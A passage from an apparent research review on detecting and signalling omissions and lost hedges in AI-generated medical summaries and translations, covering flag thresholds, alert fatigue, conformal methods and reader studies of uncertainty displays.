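A better test for merged words than backtranslation would be to change the source. The system would translate both "this drug might cause bleeding" and "this drug can cause bleeding" into German and compare the results. If they are identical, the German has lost the distinction, whatever the backtranslation shows. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman collected their merged sentence pairs by looking for identical translations, but nobody seems to have used the test to flag lost distinctions. It would need only one extra translation for each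 hedge or modal verb, though it would also flag many distinctions that make no difference to the reader.

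## Deciding when a warning is worth raising

When a detector finds a possible loss, the system still has to decide whether to tell the reader. A correct flag can prevent harm if the reader acts on it, but a false alarm wastes the reader's time, and readers who see many false alarms may start ignoring flags.

### A threshold for flagging

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the output has lost something important.
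- M is the harm if the loss goes unnoticed.
- F is the cost of a false alarm.
- h is the chance that the reader acts on the flag.

If there is a loss, a flag prevents the harm M with probability h, so its expected benefit is p × h × M. If there is no loss, the flag costs F, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The system should raise the flag when

p × h × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + h × M)

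Suppose an unnoticed loss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so that M = 50 and F = 1. If readers act on every flag, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If they act on only one flag in five, it rises to 1/11, or about 9%, because each flag prevents less harm on average while a false alarm is as harmful as before.

Doctors use similar reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that how harms are weighed to set such a threshold is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

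The probability at which someone would act also shows how they weigh the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors how likely a missing allergy would have to be before they wanted to be interrupted.

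M depends on what the output lost. In the invented scan report, losing "unless bleeding occurs" might be 500 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the threshold at about 1% even if readers acted on only one flag in five. Losing "small" from a patient leaflet might be half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold would be 67% even if readers acted on every flag.

The rule requires an accurate probability, but many detectors output only a verdict or an uncalibrated score. It also assumes that acting on a flag prevents all the harm, although a patient who reads one at midnight may have nobody to ask. Finally, it leaves out the time readers spend checking correct flags.

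The rule also assumes that a false alarm does the same harm whether or not the reader acts on it. If an ignored false alarm did no harm, h would cancel out and the threshold would stay at 2% however often readers ignored flags. The true threshold is probably between 2% and 9%. Finally, the rule assumes that adding a flag doesn't change how readers respond to the others.

### How often a flag is right

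The share of flags that are correct depends on both the detector and how common losses are. The table applies the rates from Fox and colleagues' tests to 1,000 clinical notes. The fact-by-fact pipeline had a detection rate of 24.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.7%, while the single prompt had rates of 36.9% and 6.2%.

| Notes with an important omission | Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
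|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pipeline | 74 | 19 | 80% |
| 30% | Single prompt | 111 | 43 | 72% |
| 5% | Pipeline | 12 | 26 | 32% |
| 5% | Single prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% |

The pipeline's false-alarm rate comes from only three flags on 112 complete notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%. The 32% in the table could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

Even 24% is well above the 9% threshold, so a flag that is usually wrong can still be worth raising. But the single prompt's false alarms take more effort to resolve, because the prompt doesn't name the missing fact and the doctor has to reread the note. If rereading takes 20 times as much effort as checking one fact, F is 20 and the threshold is 29% even when doctors act on every flag. The single prompt's flags would then be worth raising if 30% of notes had an important omission, but not if only 5% did.

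A note without a flag may still be incomplete. If 30% of notes have an omission, the pipeline leaves 907 of the 1,000 unflagged, and 226 of those (25%) are missing something important. That rate is above the 2% threshold for a warning, but a warning on these notes could not name a missing fact. The doctor would have to reread the whole note, and 25% is below the 29% threshold for that. The software should therefore not put a warning on unflagged notes, but it should not present them as complete.

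The real base rate is uncertain. In the companion audit of commercial AI scribes, Fox and colleagues verified an omission in 15.4% of notes, but the share with any verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewers were.

The detectors' thresholds did not transfer to the commercial notes. If 15.4% of notes have omissions, about 62% of the pipeline's flags and 52% of the single prompt's would be correct at the rates measured in the test. At the rates Fox and colleagues measured on the commercial notes, only about 30% and 26% would be correct, though some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions. A note avoids a flag from the single prompt only if it scores 10. The single prompt gave that score to 90–94% of the complete test notes, but to only 55.8% of the commercial notes without a verified error.

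After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the commercial notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the notes without one, so about 53% of its flags would be right. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold. A hospital that buys a detector would need to label some of its own notes and use them to set the threshold.

Flagging less important losses as well produces too many false alarms. When the pipeline also flagged facts graded one level below critical, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of complete notes. If 5% of notes had omissions, only 8% of those flags would be correct. Less important losses also do less harm, so they need a higher threshold for raising a warning.

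### Alert fatigue

Hospital software already interrupts doctors with warnings about the drugs they prescribe, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 were overridden.

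Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of h, the chance that a reader acts on a correct flag.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, usually after the allergy was recorded. The researchers estimate that the hospital could suppress 52–70% of the alerts, but they did not test whether this would be safe.

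Prescribers at the same hospital overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same rate as for milder ones. Most of the serious alerts may have been false too, or prescribers may have got into the habit of dismissing every alert, which the researchers consider possible.

Alert fatigue might come from having too many alerts at once or from seeing the same alert for months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders about recommended care, and clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts overall. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase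 in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

These results favour showing fewer flags and avoiding repeats over redesigning flags to look new. Suppose readers have a 20% chance of acting on a flag when it is the only one in a note, and each extra flag reduces that chance by a relative 30%. The expected number of flags acted on per note is then 0.20 with one flag, 0.28 with two, 0.29 with three and 0.27 with four, so adding the fourth lowers the total. This is only an illustration, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and could not show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

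If readers acted on only 1% of flags, as with the drug alerts, and M = 50, a flag would be worth raising only if it had at least a 67% chance of being right.

Specific alerts can have much higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. The rate stayed between 60% and 66% in each of five years, but it ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so a single value of h for a whole hospital could be misleading.

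Removing alerts can be harmless. In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Their hospital then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts probably had little effect, but the result does not show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining ones.

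Evidence from other fields is mixed on how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false and operators come to trust them less. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often regardless of the false-alarm rate. Alerts about drugs and road hazards are only a rough guide to flags about missing text, so a hospital that introduces such flags should record how often readers act on the correct ones.

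### Limiting the share of important sentences lost

A developer can choose the largest acceptable loss and set the warning threshold to stay within it, instead of estimating how bad each kind of error would be. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using past cases with known answers. Its guarantee holds if new cases come from the same population.

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied the method to summaries made of sentences copied from the source text. To keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents, it works as follows:

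- People or a language model mark the important sentences in 100 documents.
- A language model gives every sentence a score for importance.
- For each document, a program finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep 80% of the important sentences.
- The program sorts the 100 cut-offs and uses the 20th lowest for new documents.

A new document is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so only about one in five will need a lower cut-off and lose too much.

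The summaries may not be much shorter than the originals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences, the method removed 49% of sentences from customer service conversations but only 14% from doctor-patient conversations.

Copying whole sentences also preserves any hedges and exceptions within them. It would not help with the invented lease, where the definition of "Repairs" is in a different sentence from the duty to pay. The guarantee no longer applies once a language model rewrites the selected sentences, but selecting them first still helped. When Kuwahara and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to keep a given share of the important content, without selecting sentences first, it kept that share in only 55–70% of its summaries of company earnings calls.

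*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the AI-written summary unchanged and shows the reviewer source sentences that seem both important and missing from it. It limits the average share of important omissions that the reviewer is not shown. With the limit set at 15%, the actual share ranged from 2.0% to 10.4% across five sets of documents.

Reviewers had to read a lot to stay within the limit. CARE showed them 26% of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 72% for biomedical articles. For one hospital's discharge records, it showed an average of 236 of 359 sentences, so many that a reviewer might as well read the whole record.

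The guarantee applies to the average across documents, so any particular summary may still be unsafe. In the three sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one important omission that CARE did not show. All important omissions also count equally, whether the missing sentence is about a minor symptom or about when to stop taking apixaban.

Whoever labels the calibration documents decides what counts as important. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that a doctor and an administrator may disagree, and that each could calibrate the system with their own labels. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5's labels, with a human-written summary as a guide. They then had two clinicians label 15 consultations. CARE failed to show 6.7% of the important omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The second figure is above the limit.

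Written criteria make the labels more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of facts without a written scale, the models agreed little more than by chance (kappa 0.18), compared with 0.66 for two graders using a scale. Even so, when a doctor on the team regraded ten facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical, the doctor initially agreed about only one. After seeing more context, the doctor agreed about six and considered all ten clinically relevant.

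Bedi and colleagues also tested CARE with three clinicians, who completed 75 reviews. Without CARE, the clinicians noticed 50.4% of the important omissions. With it, 79.0% were either highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE, and the reviews took no longer. However, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, according to an automatic check. Showing a reviewer a missing sentence therefore does not necessarily improve the summary.

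The guarantees for translation instead apply to quality scores. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) and *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) present ways to calculate a range that should contain a translation's true quality score at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A translation that omits "unless bleeding occurs" could still have a high score and a narrow range.

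### Fixing the loss instead

The best response to a loss is often to correct the output. Restoring "possibly", "within 48 hours" and "unless bleeding occurs" would add seven words to the patient's version of the scan report, and the patient would not have to interpret a warning.

A correction also works even if readers ignore flags. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an important loss, M is 50, F is 1 and readers act on one flag in five. A flag then has an expected benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 0.7, for a net benefit of 2.3. A successful correction has an expected benefit of 15, so it is the better choice unless an unnecessary correction is more than about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm.

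The main argument against automatic correction is that it can introduce unnoticed errors, such as attaching "within 48 hours" to the wrong appointment. Corrections also make the text longer, and restoring everything would recreate the source. If the software makes corrections silently, the hospital may not learn how often its system fails. The software should therefore log each correction, check the new text against the source, and flag only the important losses that remain.

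Some losses cannot be corrected well because the source text is ambiguous or the target language has no natural equivalent. In these cases, the system has several alternatives to flagging the loss.

An AI system can keep the original wording of a critical sentence or quote it next to the simplified version. This preserves every condition and requires no judgement about which words matter. But a patient may not understand "artefact cannot be excluded", and a quotation in English is little use to someone who reads only Somali.

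The system can also ask what the reader needs. Asking whether the text is for a patient or another doctor would settle whether to keep "small". When the source is ambiguous, the system can question the author, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) shows one way to decide when to ask. It translates instructions into formal logic and keeps a set of plausible translations at each step. If the set contains only one, it continues, and otherwise it can ask for help. This lets it guarantee a chosen success rate, but the method relies on each instruction having a correct formula, whereas a summary can be good in many ways.

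Sending the text to a human is the most expensive alternative. Bedi and colleagues compared ways of controlling unsupported statements in summaries. Rejecting whole summaries removed 28–84% of them, while flagging individual sentences affected only 8–24% of sentences. Human review makes most sense when the possible harm is serious and the reader cannot act on a flag. For example, h is close to zero for a patient at home who cannot read the source text and has nobody to call, so a flag would do almost nothing however likely the loss was.

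### When one failure should block an output

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes safety checks in which good results elsewhere cannot make up for a critical failure. In a hypothetical example, a voice assistant that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign. That failure alone could prevent its use. Hussein presents the proposal as untested.

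The argument for such checks is that a system can perform well on average and still harm individual patients, but a strict check can block too many documents. If each document contains 20 critical facts, and each fact has an independent 1% chance of being lost, a check that requires every fact to be present will block about 18% of documents. Some patients may then have to wait for a translation or go without one. Passing a test also doesn't prove that a system is safe. A system that makes a critical error in 3% of documents has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test documents without one.

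A strict check is therefore most practical for a short list of failures that clinicians agree on in advance, such as a reversed negation, a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a missing instruction about when to stop a drug. The threshold rule can handle less serious losses. If an output fails the strict check, the system should correct it or send it to a human rather than only flag it, because a patient who overlooked the flag would still have the dangerous text.

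## Ways to show uncertainty to readers who can check the source

A patient who has both the radiologist's report and a plain-language version of it can compare the two. A signal helps if it prompts the comparison when something is wrong and shows where to look. The table shows seven forms of signal for the invented scan report, whose plain-language version reads "The scan shows a clot. You will have another scan. Keep taking apixaban." Bold type stands for highlighting.

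| Form | Possible wording | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | AI wrote this summary, and it may contain mistakes. | Compare the whole summary with the report |
| Hedge kept in the sentence | The radiologist saw a mark that may be a clot. | Notice the word "may" |
| Number or confidence label | The scan shows a clot. Confidence: low. | Work out what the label refers to, then check |
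| Highlighted words | The scan shows **a clot**. | Find the matching words in the report and spot the difference |
| Link to the source sentence | The scan shows a clot (see report, sentence 1). | Open the link and compare two sentences |
| Omission marker | Keep taking apixaban (a condition is missing here). | Find the condition in the report |
| List of omissions | Not in this summary: the clot is not certain, the scan should happen within 48 hours, and the permission to continue apixaban ends if you bleed. | Read the list |

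Keeping the source's hedge corrects the output, so there is no lost hedge to warn about. The sentence still has to make clear who is in doubt. "I'm not sure, but the scan shows a clot" expresses the AI system's doubt, and a patient might assume that the radiologist was certain. A label such as "confidence: low" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the diagnosis or the quality of the summary. Highlighting can mark only words that are in the output, so there is no obvious place to mark a missing time limit.

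### Doubt expressed in words

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so these were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

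The first-person wording raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant change. Accuracy plausibly improved because people checked the answers they doubted, which exposes wrong answers and usually confirms right ones. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

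Hedging correct answers, however, can make readers less accurate. In the first-person group, hedging an answer raised participants' accuracy from about 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from about 93% to 89% when the AI was right. If those differences held elsewhere, hedging at random would improve overall accuracy only when more than about a third of the AI's answers were wrong, so a reliable summariser that hedged everything would make its readers less accurate overall.

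*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. The 301 participants estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a random right answer above a random wrong one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities did so 75–78% of the time, a difference the researchers call the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, in which people's confidence matched the models' accuracy less well than the internal probabilities did.

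Both gaps narrowed when the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers estimated this by selecting existing ratings in which the two happened to match, not by running a new experiment. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a long note about how an AI system wrote a summary could reassure readers without helping them judge its accuracy.

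Better judgement about the AI did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A patient with the radiologist's report is better placed, because they can read the correct wording.

### Less trust, or better-placed trust

A signal can make people trust an AI system less without helping them find its mistakes. To separate the two effects, we need to know how often people agree with the AI when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. Two later experiments reported both figures. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people factual questions and varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions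 and varied how finely the display showed uncertainty.

The table gives the percentage of answers on which participants agreed with the AI. "Wording" refers to Kim and colleagues' experiment, "sources" to the experiment with links, and "detail" to Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

| Experiment | Signal | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | None | 88.5 | 67.0 | 21.5 |
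| Wording | Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7 | 59.9 | 28.8 |
| Wording | First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2 | 52.2 | 38.0 |
| Sources | None | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Sources | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Detail | None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 |
| Detail | One score for the whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 |
| Detail | A score for each reasoning step | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
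| Detail | Highlighted words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 |

A useful uncertainty signal increases the difference between how often people agree with an AI's right answers and how often they agree with its wrong ones. A signal that only lowers trust reduces agreement with both. First-person doubt and source links increased the difference, mostly by reducing agreement with wrong answers. In the second experiment, the difference starts below zero because the researchers chose questions on which most people's intuitions are wrong. Explanations alone made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or not.

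None of the displays in the third experiment clearly widened the difference. The single score seems to have narrowed it, although the variation between displays was not statistically significant. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result from earlier research. Confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's overall accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

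In all three experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Readers would have less reason to check a system that rarely makes mistakes, so these effects may be smaller in practice.

### Numbers, labels and exact phrases

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested whether labels change first impressions. The 5,151 participants, all US adults, saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some screenshots included a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

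Among participants who saw some indication of confidence, accuracy ratings on a 1-to-5 scale averaged 3.77 for answers marked as high-confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence signal therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, and its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. Labels that are often wrong will lead readers to misplace their trust.

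When participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicator types disappeared. Their trust fell further, on average, if the answer had carried a high-confidence signal. Participants could not look anything up, so the experiment measured their impressions and not whether a label would lead them to check.

In interviews, eight AI users aged 16 to 29 understood percentages in different ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment they produced the lowest initial trust. A patient who sees "50%" beside "clot" could easily mistake the summary's score for the chance of having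 a clot.

How much readers rely on an answer also depends on the exact phrase used to express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for two phrases that a model might use interchangeably.

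Models do not reliably choose the right phrase on their own. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how well the hedges in models' answers separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 mini scored 0.54 to 0.76 on three sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance. Telling it to hedge when uncertain raised the scores to between 0.60 and 0.81. These hedges concerned the model's own knowledge rather than doubt expressed in a source text.

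### Highlighted words

Highlighting seems to suit summaries because it can point to one doubtful word in an otherwise sound text. Villavicencio and colleagues tested it with answers from GPT-4o mini, using darker red for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. Participants could hover over a word to see its score. Other participants saw one score for the whole answer, or a diagram of the supporting and opposing arguments with a score for each.

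Highlighting increased overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning should reduce it. The diagram left agreement unchanged but discouraged checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% when there was no uncertainty display, and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for participants to judge the answer without outside evidence. No display improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

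The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of highlighting. Some other results are more favourable. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but also made them reject more right ones.

Word probabilities are a poor basis for highlighting lost information, because a model can assign high probability to wording that drops a hedge. The highlighting would have to be based on a comparison with the source text. Asking readers to mark doubtful passages themselves, as *U-Lens* (2026) did in a preparatory study, would not solve this either, because a sentence that has lost its hedge, such as "The scan shows a clot", does not sound doubtful.

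Unmarked text can also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages of text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything outside the highlighting. The method is also least likely to mark a false claim that the model repeats every time it answers. If a summary highlighted "a clot" but not "Keep taking apixaban", a patient might assume the instruction was safe to follow.

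### Links to the source sentence

A link lets readers judge for themselves, but in the experiment with source links, 189 of the 308 participants opened none. Participants opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to do so.

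Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study relied on links without opening them. One wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, the answer was probably right. Others in the later experiment said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. A link can therefore raise trust in a summary that the linked page contradicts.

Printing the source sentence beside the summary would remove the need to click. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts and expandable text to pop-ups, and wanted to see which part of a source supported each claim. Printing the two side by side would work unusually well for the scan report, because the summary's three sentences correspond to the report's three, and the original sentences contain every hedge and condition that the summary lost.

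Source sentences help less when the missing information is elsewhere in the document, like the definition of "Repairs" in the invented lease. If a discharge summary omits an allergy altogether, the summary has no sentence about the allergy to link to the source.

### Showing what the summary left out

Most of these experiments tested signals of doubt about whether an answer is true, which do not help readers notice omissions. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows omissions. Red cards beside each AI answer about a set of scientific papers listed relevant claims under the heading "Claims omitted from answer", and a bar showed the share of relevant claims that the answer included. The interface also marked claims in the answer that the papers did not seem to support.

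Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used this interface and a simpler one with links to source passages. In each, they edited a draft of about 300 words that an AI model had written about plans for Mars missions. Their trust in the AI was lower with the omission cards, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. Their editing did not change significantly. The researchers measured it as

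reliance = 1 − (word edits) / (number of words in the longer version)

after removing very common words, so that 1 means no edits. The averages were 0.75 with the cards and 0.73 without. Participants also found the interface with the cards harder to use.

This measure would barely change after the most important corrections to a medical summary. For example, adding "unless bleeding occurs" to a 300-word text would lower the score by one or two hundredths. The cards also described omissions from the chatbot's answers rather than from the draft participants were editing. They were also only one part of the new interface, so the experiment cannot show whether a short list of a summary's own omissions would help.

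Bedi and colleagues came closer to that case when they tested CARE, which shows reviewers the sentences that seem to be missing, but CARE did not lead to better edits either. Both studies suggest that a signal should point out the problem and make it easy to correct, for example with a button that inserts the missing condition, though neither study tested this.

Lawyers have a similar need when they check summaries of depositions, the records of sworn testimony taken before a trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes an interface that places two AI summaries side by side and lists facts missing from both, each with a citation to the testimony. This would help a lawyer who might otherwise treat agreement between the summaries as evidence that they were complete.

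Some findings about doubtful answers probably apply to omissions too. Prompts to check are most useful when the reader can find the correct information, and a summary's source text usually contains it. Readers also often skip steps that require a click. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, because comparing two sentences is easier than researching a medical question. Nobody seems to have compared an omission marker within the sentence with a separate list of omissions, or with the question-and-answer format that Trienes and colleagues proposed.

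### Disclaimers and product features

General disclaimers require no detector, but they do not identify what is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues note that major AI platforms warn users to double-check answers and that people often accept wrong ones anyway. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a disclaimer with other signals on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite it as evidence that a simple disclaimer that stays on screen can be effective. The paper cautions that results from one task may not apply to another.

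Readers may also overlook a notice. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested search summaries that emphasised either benefits or harms. The researchers acknowledge that their AI label was in small type and that some participants may not have realised an AI had written the summary. Readers could easily miss a disclaimer in similar type, and the summary could still change their minds.

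*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined medical disclaimers in AI models' answers to medical questions and interpretations of medical images. According to Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, these disclaimers became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025, and publicly available models rarely included them by the end of that period. The researchers are concerned that patients will overestimate the authority of the answers.

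Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now commonly link to sources, but a linked page may not support the claim or may not exist, according to Warren and colleagues. When summarizing a single document, software can avoid citing nonexistent text by showing a source sentence only if it appears word for word in the original. The reader, or a separate check, would still have to determine whether the summary preserved the source sentence's meaning.

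## How people use warnings about a translation they cannot read

Often nobody involved can compare a translation with its source text. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient discharge instructions translated into Chinese may be able to read only English, and the patient only Chinese. The doctor cannot see an error, and the patient has no reason to suspect one if the Chinese is fluent. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey that found doctors were adopting AI translation faster than any other use of AI, so more of them will face this decision.

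### Quality labels and backtranslation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later studies build on. The researchers recruited 65 doctors who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The researchers favoured sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

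For each sentence, the doctors decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again, 35 of them with a backtranslation by Google Translate and the other 30 with one of three labels based on a quality estimation score: the meaning was consistent with the source, the translation kept most of the meaning, or it kept only some and missed significant parts.

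The main measure was *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises it in wrong ones. For S sentences,

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (±c/5)

where c is the doctor's confidence, and the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. Passing on an adequate translation and withholding an inadequate one both count as right. A decision made with a confidence of 4 therefore adds 0.8 if it is right and subtracts 0.8 if it is wrong.

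The average score rose from 0.112 to 0.196 with quality labels but hardly changed with backtranslation, from 0.079 to 0.086. Backtranslation was much better at exposing dangerous errors, though. The table gives the percentage of doctors who made the right decision on six of the riskier sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Backtranslation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
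| Epilepsy diagnosis and seizure drugs | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |

### How both results can be true

The doctors who saw labels did better on the adequate translations, and those who saw backtranslations did better on the inadequate ones. Confidence-weighted accuracy weights both kinds of decision equally, so it can favour the group that did worse on inadequate translations, where mistakes are more dangerous.

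Suppose two doctors judge the 15 good and 13 bad translations, always with a confidence of 4. Dr A shares 13 of the good ones and six of the bad ones. Dr B is more suspicious and shares six good ones and one bad one. Dr A is right 20 times out of 28 and scores 0.34, while Dr B is right 18 times and scores 0.23. But if sharing a bad translation does ten times as much harm as withholding a good one, Dr A's mistakes do more than three times as much harm as Dr B's (62 units against 19).

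The labels explain much of the difference. Of the 13 inadequate translations, three received the lowest label, six the middle one and four the highest. The two translations rated high risk both received the middle label, so doctors assessing the Chinese translation about antibiotics were told that it kept most of the meaning, and nearly half would have handed it over. The life-threatening translation received the lowest label, and 80% of the doctors withheld it.

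A doctor who passed on only the translations with the highest label would have been right about 19 of the 28 and would have withheld seven of the nine that carried moderate or greater risk. A doctor who also passed on those with the middle label would have been right about 17 and would have withheld only two of the nine. Changing the middle label to "do not use without checking" might therefore have prevented many dangerous decisions, but the researchers did not test other wordings.

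Backtranslation may also have made doctors more suspicious of all translations, including good ones. Withholding a translation can also do harm, because the patient may go home without written instructions. The doctors had to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions in person, so withholding the translation was less harmful than it would often be in practice.

Doctors later rated how confident they would be using their tool at work, giving the quality labels 2.6 out of 5 and Google Translate with backtranslation 1.6. Backtranslation exposed more dangerous errors, and it is reasonable that seeing so many mistakes left doctors less confident. But a hospital that chose between the tools by asking its staff might pick the less safe one.

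### Four kinds of help with Spanish

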